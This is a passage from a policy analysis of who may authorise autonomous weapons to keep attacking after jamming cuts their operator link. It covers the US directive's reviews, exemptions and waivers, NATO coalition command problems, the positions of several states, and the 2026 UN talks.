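The rule about ending an attack or obtaining input is on the first checklist but not the second. It still applies to fielded weapons as general policy, and a test with realistic jamming should expose a drone that breaks it. But software changes a good deal between a design review and a finished weapon, so it would make sense for officials to check for compliance twice.

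For most smaller programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, at the end of the phase in which engineers reduce technical risk. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase and does not prohibit any particular weapon. A laboratory can therefore build and fly a fail-deadly prototype before any of the three officials reviews it. It cannot send the prototype to war without their review, because the Department of Defense counts any operational use, including that of prototypes, as fielding.

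A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they approved a drone that flies home when jammed, an update that lets it hunt for targets instead should clearly go back to them for another review.

A harder case is one where the jamming gets worse but the drone stays the same. Suppose the reviewers accepted a fail-deadly setting expecting one drone in 20 to lose contact, and a year later 18 in 20 do. A setting meant for rare accidents would then govern nearly every flight. Enemy countermeasures are a listed reason for a new review, but only for modified versions, and nobody has modified this drone. The only remaining safeguard is the services' general duty to watch for changes that call for more testing.

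It is uncertain whether that monitoring happens. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. The projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as systems that identify targets, and nothing indicates that any had gone through senior review. Still, such monitoring is a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon.

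Outsiders also cannot check the reviews. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have been through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan thinks the directive is most naturally read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but concedes that the Pentagon has never said this directly. The directive alone cannot support that conclusion, because it sets out a procedure for approving such weapons and outsiders do not know which, if any, have passed.

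### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel, meaning equipment and not people, to protect staffed bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.
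4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming it.

The first exemption covers most weapons that complete a chosen attack after losing contact. Tan mentions an American example, the Switchblade 600. Earlier versions of this loitering munition could pursue a selected target on their own if the data link failed, though an operator still flew them until the final dive.

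These weapons are exempt from the senior review but not from the other rules. The services must still test them and have lawyers review them, and the weapons must still stop or obtain input when they cannot stay within their limits. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires a written record of each claimed exemption, before development and again before fielding. A working group from the offices concerned can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only if a service or agency asks.

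The other way to bypass the review is to get a waiver. In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for one. A combatant commander, who would feel the need first, must send the request through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require anyone to announce them.

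A waiver removes the senior review and its two checklists, but the services must still have lawyers review every weapon, and the rule on stopping still applies. A drone with a waiver could reach the front without the three officials' approval and still have to stop attacking at 15:00. Heavy jamming is a likely reason for calling a need urgent, so the first waiver requests would probably include fail-deadly weapons.

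### When an exempt defence loses its operator

The second exemption exists for weapons like Aegis, whose crew is aboard the ship it defends. The 2023 text extends it to "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. For example, an automatic gun on a hill five kilometres from a base could pick out and shoot down incoming drones while an operator at the base watches by radio and can stop it. An enemy could then jam the radio and send 30 drones.

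The gun is exempt from review only if it counts as operator-supervised, so its operators must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, even when jamming has made it fail. If the gun stops firing when the radio fails, it keeps its exemption, but the base loses its defence during a raid. If it keeps firing, its operators cannot stop it. It would then seem never to have qualified for the exemption, because its designers knew that jamming would cut the operators off, so the three officials should have reviewed it before development began.

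The definition expressly includes cases of failure, so the gun cannot be defended by arguing that the definition concerns what the weapon was designed to allow and that no design can guarantee a working link at every moment. A better defence relies on the words "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the gun can do little harm while it is out of contact, the operator may regain control in time.

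The risk of a wrong shot rises with the length of the outage. Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly or civilian aircraft comes within the gun's reach every 20 minutes on average, and the software mistakes one such aircraft in 200 for an attacking drone. In a ten-minute outage, half an aircraft comes within reach on average, so about one outage in 400 leads to a wrong shot. In a 12-hour outage the average is 36 aircraft, and the chance of at least one wrong shot is about one in six. A gun that keeps firing for ten minutes and then stops may well satisfy the definition, but a gun that fires until the link returns does not. The directive gives no figure, so someone in the service that buys the gun has to choose one.

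The cheapest solution is a second way to control the gun, such as a buried cable or a soldier beside it with a switch, and either is easy to arrange on a hill.

It is much harder for the third exemption, which covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A drone boat's operator is somewhere else, and the link may be their only connection to it. If the boat keeps shooting at approaching aircraft after losing the link, it is showing the narrow form of fail-deadly behaviour, in which a weapon defends only itself. Restricting the exemption to materiel targets doesn't fully protect people, because a helicopter with a crew is also materiel. Crewed aircraft can also be misidentified, as in 2003, when a Patriot battery destroyed the Tornado after it was misidentified as a missile.

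More of these defences are on the way. In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov. Approvers must issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These ordinary approvals are the main check on a weapon that skips senior review. None of the memo's five principles, as ExecutiveGov lists them, covers what the weapon does when its operator cannot reach it.

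### Which commander may use the setting

The Pentagon's approvals admit a fail-deadly weapon to service but do not specify who may release it. The directive requires combatant commanders to use the weapon as its testers, trainers and approvers expected, and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. They must not employ or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without specific approval. Even a four-star commander therefore cannot have technicians unlock a drone's hunting mode in the field without that approval. The directive refers to "persons who authorize the use" of these weapons but does not specify their rank or level of command.

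Neither the 2023 text of the directive nor the version before it requires a human operator to be in the loop. A Defense Department official nevertheless said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out before the 2023 update that the phrase "in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

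Deveraux wrote in January 2026 that Pentagon policy has a clear gap on how autonomous weapons should be used. The directive explains how to develop and test them, but its guidance on using them amounts to acting with appropriate care and within the law, which could apply to any weapon. Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short document. The directive leaves joint doctrine to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and no public doctrine seems to explicitly assign authority over fail-safe and fail-deadly behaviour. The classified rules of engagement, or the orders for a particular operation, may well do so.

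In the absence of a specific rule, the general ones give a partial answer:

| Behaviour after loss of contact | Approval before the weapon enters service | Who may choose it for a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The setting adds no requirement | Any commander over the unit, since it only tightens the rules |
| Completing a chosen attack | No senior review, if the weapon has no autonomous mode | No level named; presumably whoever holds release authority |
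| Fail-deadly, for an exempt defence | No senior review, but only if operators can still stop the weapon before the damage is unacceptable | No level named; presumably whoever commands the defence |
| Fail-deadly, for any other weapon | Senior review or a waiver | No level named; by default the combatant commander, or a subordinate to whom that commander delegates it |

A captain can order the company's drones to return when jammed, unless a superior has ordered otherwise. A captain who wants fail-deadly behaviour instead needs permission from whichever headquarters holds the authority to approve it, and the public rules do not identify that headquarters. If nobody has withheld the authority, a combatant commander could in principle delegate it far down the chain of command.

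### How far down the authority should go

One view is that only very senior commanders should grant a machine the freedom to kill, because the consequences of a mistake may reach far beyond the unit that made it. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that one friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflight, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego was writing about the rewriting of the directive and proposed no release level. His warning is still relevant to that choice, because a battalion commander has little idea what a host government will tolerate and no say in repairing the damage.

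Deveraux argues that a rule reserving release authority for the Secretary of War or a combatant commander would be easy to write but too restrictive, because it would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that few units ever used. Deveraux proposes that the level of authority should instead vary with the theatre and the weapon, as it already does for scatterable mines and the Army Tactical Missile System, a long-range missile. A division or a joint task force, a headquarters that commands units from several services, could authorise the most controversial weapons, which would operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could authorise the less controversial ones.

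Deveraux attaches conditions to this. Operators would need a formal qualification, modelled on the Army's course for soldiers who direct joint fires, which combines classroom work with graded simulated missions. The Pentagon could publish overall restrictions, for example on certain types of target. Mission planners would then fill in a checklist with flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. After an unintended attack, investigators would follow a set procedure and share what they learned, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

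Senior release need not delay a search, because with advance approval the commander signs before anyone has seen the launcher. A general could approve the day's searches at breakfast, but by the afternoon the general's information about the valley would be hours old. A brigade commander who approves the same search at 13:50 can look at the latest pictures first, and may know that a column of refugees set off at noon.

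The division or task force knows which other friendly units will cross the valley, and it is more likely than the junior headquarters to know whether the target matters enough to justify the risk. It makes sense for the senior headquarters to set the outer limits and the junior one to decide on the launch, and Deveraux's scheme more or less does this.

The scheme has no rule for the checklist item that matters most after jamming, which is how long a drone may work without human contact. The limit could be five minutes or three hours, and Deveraux does not say whether the commander who releases the drone also sets it. It would be better to treat releasing a drone and setting its time limit as separate powers. A brigade could launch drones on its own authority if they go home or complete a chosen attack when jammed, but would need the division's permission for drones that may keep hunting.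 The Army's rules already make a similar distinction for mines delivered by truck or artillery, based on how long the mines last.

There is also reason to doubt Deveraux's claim that planning by a trained and certified staff is enough human judgment to justify the launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures too, and a staff can complete every step on a checklist and still be wrong. The qualification is only a proposal, so the Pentagon ought to train battalion staffs before delegating release to them, because they have no certified training in using that power.

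### What changed in 2026

Policy changed quickly during 2026, but most of the changes did not address weapons release. April's targeting doctrine has a passage on AI systems that initiate actions under human monitoring, but the passage does not amend the directive. Such a system would still need senior review if it selected and attacked targets by itself. If monitoring were its only human control, jamming could remove that control.

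The White House order of 5 June requires the directive to be updated by 3 September but specifies little about what the new text should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but also for eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It provides for a classified annex, so any new rule on release could be secret.

Under the same order, manufacturers have no part in the decision. It directs the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which the armed forces depend without the government's approval. A company that wanted its drones to be fail-safe could not impose this after delivery. The provision followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use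 of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures in February and March, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. It may be classified, or the Pentagon may be late. Until one appears, outsiders can use only the 2023 text. Gallego asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries. He had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after writing.

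The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The reporting requirement is the most useful part for learning how these weapons behave, and it resembles what Deveraux recommends. The human-judgment clause would give the directive's vaguest phrase the force of law without defining it. The US told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable in a policy, but a court or an inspector would find the phrase hard to apply.

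Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, is less worried about the directive being rewritten, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions to use force into law. But the bill, as NOTUS and Arms Control Today describe it, does not specify which level of command must make those decisions.

The largest change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and it would build and provide autonomous and robotic equipment for the whole force, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander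 and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability.

Vincent reports that creating the command requires a new law. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but its planned budget and buying powers may require legislation. The second account is more specific and probably right. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests. If Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo.

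Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons. The mission statement does not mention release authority. The command could, however, take on the training and certification that Deveraux wants some organisation to be responsible for. The memo also required the command's planners to direct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December.

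Special Operations Command, whose budget and buying powers Hegseth has cited as a model, already has two roles under the directive. It develops autonomous weapons and submits them for senior review, as the Army and Navy do, and its commander has a combatant commander's duties when using them. If the new command follows that pattern, its four-star officer could submit a fail-deadly drone for review and train the people who launch it. Central Command would presumably still decide whether to fly the drone in its own region and what the drone should do there if the link fails.

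## How NATO, Britain, Ukraine, China and others assign the authority

American rules name the officials who approve a fail-deadly weapon for service, but not the commander who may turn on the fail-deadly setting. Other governments publish less. Allies face the added problem that one country's drone may fly under another country's commander.

### How NATO's members hold lethal authority together

NATO owns few weapons. Its members lend it forces for an operation but keep what NATO calls full command over them, which no NATO commander ever holds. The NATO commander usually receives operational control and can then assign missions to a borrowed brigade, but the brigade's government can still bring it home.

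The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government has a seat, sets NATO's rules of engagement by consensus. Military commanders propose rules for an operation, the members' senior officers comment on them in the Military Committee, and the Council approves those it can agree on. A commander who later finds the rules too restrictive asks for broader ones through the same route. A commander may also hold back a permission that the Council has granted and release it to lower headquarters only when they need it. NATO does not normally publish the rules for a current operation.

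Each government can then set tighter limits, known as caveats, for its own troops. In Afghanistan several governments kept their soldiers out of the south, where the fighting was heaviest, and NATO commanders sometimes learned of a caveat only when a unit turned down a task.

National limits have usually depended on somebody who could refuse an order. In June 1999 Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO did. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander, ordered General Mike Jackson, the British commander on the ground, to block the runways. Jackson refused, and the British government supported him. A government cannot send instructions to a drone that has lost contact, so any national limit on it has to be in the software before take-off.

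NATO's members agreed principles for military AI and revised them in 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional reading website, quotes their standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This would not cover a fail-deadly drone that keeps hunting when jammed, as its commander intended. Carey complains in the Lieber Institute article that NATO's command-and-control specialists concluded only that where a person must remain responsible "depends on the impact of the decision at a given moment".

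NATO is building a drone and sensor network along its border with Russia and Belarus. Officials want software to help fly the drones while people decide what to hit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. Ben Schiff, an American major who works on the network's data system, wants to automate the search for targets, the dull part of the flight, because no army has a million pilots. The plan needs a working link to the drone when a person chooses the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that some NATO members are debating whether to relax their limits on machine targeting.

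### One ally's drone under another ally's commander

Oktenli (2026) asks in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* whose rules apply when two allies take part in the same attack and only one would permit it. One ally might require a person to authorise each attack, another might allow autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and a third might treat the same shot as self-defence that needs no special permission.

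Suppose a German brigade commander has operational control of an American drone unit whose drones have a fail-deadly setting. The alliance's rules permit attacks on air-defence launchers. The commander orders attacks on launchers in a valley until 15:00, and jamming cuts one drone's link at 14:20.

Three authorities should have agreed before that drone could find and attack targets on its own. The Council's rules must not forbid it. The United States must have approved the weapon for that use, and someone in the American chain of command must have permitted it on this mission. A German officer cannot give that permission. The German commander must also be willing and legally able to order it. Any of the three can refuse, and neither of the others can overrule the refusal, so a properly planned mission follows the strictest of the three positions.

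The danger arises when nobody asks about the drone's setting. The Council's rules may cover launchers but not who picks them. The German commander may write the order with a human pilot in mind, while the American crew loads its usual setting. At 14:30 the commander sees refugees entering the valley and cancels the attack. The crew acknowledges, but the drone keeps hunting for another half hour. This is the reverse of an undeclared caveat, because the drone has a freedom that the commander did not know about.

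Oktenli lists three parties that could be responsible for such a strike: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the data, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for attack. Nobody has designated any of them in advance. In the valley, responsibility should depend on who knew about the setting. If the Americans declared it and the German commander approved the mission anyway, the commander has approved the hunt. If they never mentioned it, the officer who loaded it bears more responsibility.

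With the nationalities reversed, an American commander has German drones whose government forbids them to choose targets. The commander cannot order the Germans to change the setting and has to plan around it. The invented numbers used earlier for a raid of 40 drones, with jamming cutting off 90 percent of them, give an idea of the cost:

| Who decides the setting | Valid hits | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
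| All 40 drones are fail-deadly | 18.6 | 1.1 |
| Each ally decides for its own 20: half fail-deadly, half fail-safe | 10.5 | 0.56 |
| The strictest ally's rule covers all 40, which are fail-safe | 2.4 | 0.02 |

Oktenli proposes that, before allies field a shared autonomous system, each declare its threshold in a form that software can read. The system would apply the strictest threshold and log which one it used, and the allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. The declaration is the best part of the proposal, because it would have exposed the difference over the valley before take-off. The system could also apply the thresholds under jamming, since they would already be on board.

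Applying the strictest threshold to every member is harder to defend, because one cautious member could ground an ally's drones while that ally's soldiers were under fire. Governments would respond by keeping their best weapons out of the shared system. A narrower rule would apply a member's limit only to attacks that involve its commander, sensors or weapons.

The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions offers a precedent. Its members may fight alongside countries that still use these weapons, but may not expressly request cluster munitions when they alone control which munitions are used. Under a similar rule, the German commander could accept the American drones but could not order the hunt.

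Oktenli doubts that a coalition commander can settle such disputes, because autonomous attacks are meant to run faster than any commander can decide. That is true of the attack itself, but with advance approval the commander decides before launch, so the allies have hours or weeks to discover that they disagree.

Germany and the United States disagree about autonomous weapons. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2021 to reject lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and to press for an international ban, while the US directive allows autonomous weapons under "appropriate" human judgment. The German coalition collapsed in 2024, and the agreement was between parties and never set rules for brigade commanders.

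### Britain

British ministers approve the rules of engagement for British forces, and commanders work within them. The UK government told the United Nations in 2024 that human judgement will always be necessary throughout the development and use of autonomous weapons, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The Cove quotes a November 2024 instruction to the armed forces as calling for "appropriate human oversight", and a related policy paper as calling for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". None of these phrases requires human involvement after launch.

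In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove that person if necessary because its adversaries would not care about having one. According to the Spanish news agency EFE's report *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana*, Carns suggested that some British weapons already work this way, with missile systems that find, identify and hit their own targets. It was unclear whether his remarks marked a change of official policy.

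The two halves of the minister's remark, which Carey calls contradictory, are compatible if a named commander decides beforehand when and on what conditions the person comes out of the loop. Carns did not name such a commander. If "necessary" means "when the enemy jams the link", the enemy would decide when the wider permission begins.

Brimstone, an older British missile, was designed to search an area for armoured vehicles by radar and to destroy itself if it found none. Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan required a person to keep control of the attack, so the Royal Air Force bought a version that the crew could also guide with a laser. The missile could still search on its own, but the rules did not permit commanders to rely on that ability.

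Britain also has no official working definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee asked for one in December 2023. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, refused in April 2024, arguing that hostile states could use a definition in negotiations to constrain responsible ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. Britain has told the UN that it does not have or plan to develop autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human involvement. Without a definition, that promise is hard to check, because only the government can say what involvement is appropriate.

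The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) puts over £5 billion into autonomous systems over four years and pays for work on swarms of AI-enabled drones for "contested operational environments", which presumably means places where communications links fail. It promises that "clear policy frameworks" on the responsible use of AI will follow. Those frameworks would be the natural place to state who may authorise weapons release and what a system should do by default when it loses contact.

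In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, British policy analysts Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" in the American technology on which Britain depends. If a supplier or its government could disable a British drone, British commanders would not have sole control of it.

### France

France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control. Building on this, the ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, defined the two kinds of weapon in 2021. A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own operating rules beyond a fixed framework, particularly the rules for attacking targets, and can act without human command assessing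 the situation. A partially autonomous lethal weapon has some autonomy in functions such as identifying or attacking targets but stays within a framework that its commanders have set. The committee said France should renounce the first kind but may use the second under conditions.

The French definition of a fully autonomous weapon is much narrower than the American definition of an autonomous one. A drone that hunts launchers in one valley until 15:00 is autonomous under the US directive. In France it would probably count as partially autonomous, because the commander set the target type, place and time and the drone cannot change them. France's renunciation of fully autonomous weapons therefore does not rule out a fail-deadly weapon that stays within its orders.

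Under the committee's conditions, human command has to set each mission and its limits, so someone in the chain of command must hold the authority to permit unsupervised attacks, though the committee does not specify a rank. The committee also recommended emergency ways to deactivate such weapons, including for when communications are lost. This is closer to a public position on lost contact than most governments have offered, but it was advice to a minister. The French forces keep their rules of engagement and weapon settings secret.

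### Ukraine

Ukraine has more experience with this question than any other country in this section but has published no rule on it. The president is commander-in-chief, and the military command decides how units may use their drones, but no public document specifies what rank is needed to let a drone choose its own target. Ukrainian soldiers and companies keep saying that people must remain at the centre of the fighting, according to the Politico report.

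In practice, a Ukrainian drone that loses its link usually completes the attack its pilot has chosen. Ukraine plans to go further, and Carey describes its stated goal as fewer operators supervising more aircraft, along with fully autonomous attacks. The then defence minister's account of testing self-targeting drones in Crimea suggests that somebody senior had approved the tests. Whoever approved them must also have decided what the drones could attack and when they had to stop, but neither decision is public.

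Ukraine nevertheless backed, or was at least willing to accept, a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that cites the Guardian. Ukraine risked little by supporting a protocol that Russia could be relied on to block. In 2025 it also began leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so it may stop supporting limits if they start to deprive it of weapons.

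### Israel

Israeli diplomats have argued for years that the existing law of war is enough to govern autonomous weapons. In the UN talks they have described a form of advance approval, in which people exercise judgment at several stages, including development, testing, approval and the decision to use the weapon.

Israel has exported weapons that work this way for decades, including the Harpy. The manufacturer advertises that an operator can abort an attack by the Harpy's successor, the Harop, but this is possible only while the communications link works. The Israeli military has not published which commander may release such a weapon to search by itself, or what the Harop does if its link fails.

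The main public dispute about Israel concerns people who approve a machine's suggestions. Cole and Wilkinson recount that human rights organisations and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, in part through its reported use of an AI-assisted targeting system called Lavender. Israel denies the allegations. Even if they are true, Lavender would nominate targets and officers would order the strikes, so the case is little help in determining who may send an unsupervised weapon.

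### Russia

Russian diplomats define a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out combat or support tasks without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance is wide, because a small drone that explodes on its target is arguably a munition. If so, the Molniya drones that reached Zaporizhzhia in July would not count as autonomous weapons under Russia's definition, however autonomous their software was.

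Russia has said more than most states about stopping a weapon. Its 2019 paper to the UN talks called for a control system that lets a human operator, or a higher-level control system, change the weapon's mode or deactivate it partly or completely. A higher-level control system can be software, so a drone switched off by its onboard supervisory software would satisfy the paper with no person involved. The paper did not cover what happens when the communications link fails. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control.

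Russian practice appears to fall short even of this. If Ukrainian investigators are right that the drones over Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for an operator, no person could have intervened after launch, and a higher-level system could have done so only if it was on board. Russia's president is supreme commander and its General Staff directs operations, but Russia has not published who approved those flights or which rules governed them.

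### China

The Chinese Communist Party controls the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China has not published which commander below the commission may release an autonomous weapon, but it has given the UN an unusually specific description of the weapons it would ban.

In a 2022 working paper, Chinese diplomats divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. They gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics, largely the same ones as in their 2018 paper:

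- It is lethal.
- It has no human intervention or control during the whole process of carrying out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It can learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and complies with the law of war, and people can suspend it at any time.

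On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. A builder could then escape the ban by removing one of them, and the easiest to remove is the impossibility of termination. A radio command that works on the test range would be enough, and a timer might be too. The drone in the valley stops at 15:00 on its own clock, attacks only launchers and does not learn, so it would not count as unacceptable even if jamming cuts off its communications at 14:20.

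The fail-deadly drone isn't acceptable either, because the paper requires that people can suspend it at any time, and nobody can from 14:20 to 15:00. So neither definition covers a fail-deadly drone that has lost contact. A fail-safe drone fits the acceptable category much better, because it has already stopped attacking by the time nobody can suspend its attacks.

China's phrase "at any time" is also too strict if meant literally. Nobody can suspend an artillery shell or most fire-and-forget missiles once fired, and China has plenty of both. A drone would also fail the requirement in the last few seconds of a chosen attack. The sensible meaning is that people must be able to stop a weapon for as long as it is choosing targets, which would rule out fail-deadly behaviour altogether. China has not said that it reads the phrase this way, and it has not had to, because its two categories leave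 a gap between them.

### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Decisions need consensus, so any one government can block them. The expert group's existing mandate ran out at the end of 2026, which SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had called a "critical juncture". SIPRI found some common ground among states but too little political will.

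The experts had prepared a text on "elements for an instrument". By September most countries at the talks supported a draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed. American diplomats formally asked at least six governments for their support.

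Campaigners wanted the November review conference to adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In October, 163 states had voted for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed opening talks on binding rules.

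The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The experts will recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), while the ICRC regretted it as a missed opportunity.

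Britain joined the consensus. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament afterwards that the experts would consider how existing law applies, what measures would put it into practice, and whether states need new law. He also said humans must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets, but did not say when they must be involved.

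The new mandate does not obviously cover who may authorise what. Governments have come closest to agreement on lost contact in the experts' 2023 report, which they adopted by consensus. Under one line of it, states are to limit a weapon's duration, area and scale when necessary, including by building in mechanisms that destroy, deactivate or neutralise it automatically. Such a mechanism works without a radio, so it would end a jammed drone's hunt. "When necessary" leaves the timing to each government, so a drone complies whether it deactivates itself after six minutes or six hours.

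### What Washington and Beijing said in November

Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control.

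The agreement that Bessent described does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, although the two governments did put their 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons in writing. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* reports that Bessent did not make clear whether the leaders had agreed on a written mechanism. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

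Bessent's wording also varied within one interview. He first said that people must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. A drone that chooses which launcher to attack would break that agreement, unless the commander's earlier approval counts as involvement. He then said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. A commander who orders 40 fail-deadly drones into a valley would meet that condition, since a person launched them, and one drone's attack on one launcher is hardly a major operation. The second version would permit nearly all the fail-deadly weapons that the first would forbid, and without a text there is no way to tell which one the two presidents meant.

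### The states compared

| State | Who may permit attacks without a further human decision | Lost contact, or the power to stop the weapon | What is not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministers approve the rules of engagement; no rank named for this use | Promises human involvement suited to the context; no stated default for a lost link | A working definition; who may take the human "out of the loop" |
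| France | Human command, which sets the mission and its limits; no rank named | Advisers recommended emergency deactivation, including for lost communications | Whether that advice governs weapons in service; rules of engagement |
| Ukraine | No public rule | Terminal guidance completes a pilot's chosen attack | Who approved the self-targeting tests, and their limits |
| Israel | No rank named; officials describe human judgment at several stages, up to the decision to employ | The Harop's maker advertises an abort function, which needs a link | What happens when the link fails; release levels |
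| Russia | No rank named; each state should choose its own forms of control | Its 2019 paper wants an operator or a higher-level system able to deactivate the weapon | Who approved the Zaporizhzhia flights; any rule for a lost link |
| China | The Central Military Commission at the top; no lower level named | People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | Whether that applies under jamming; release levels |
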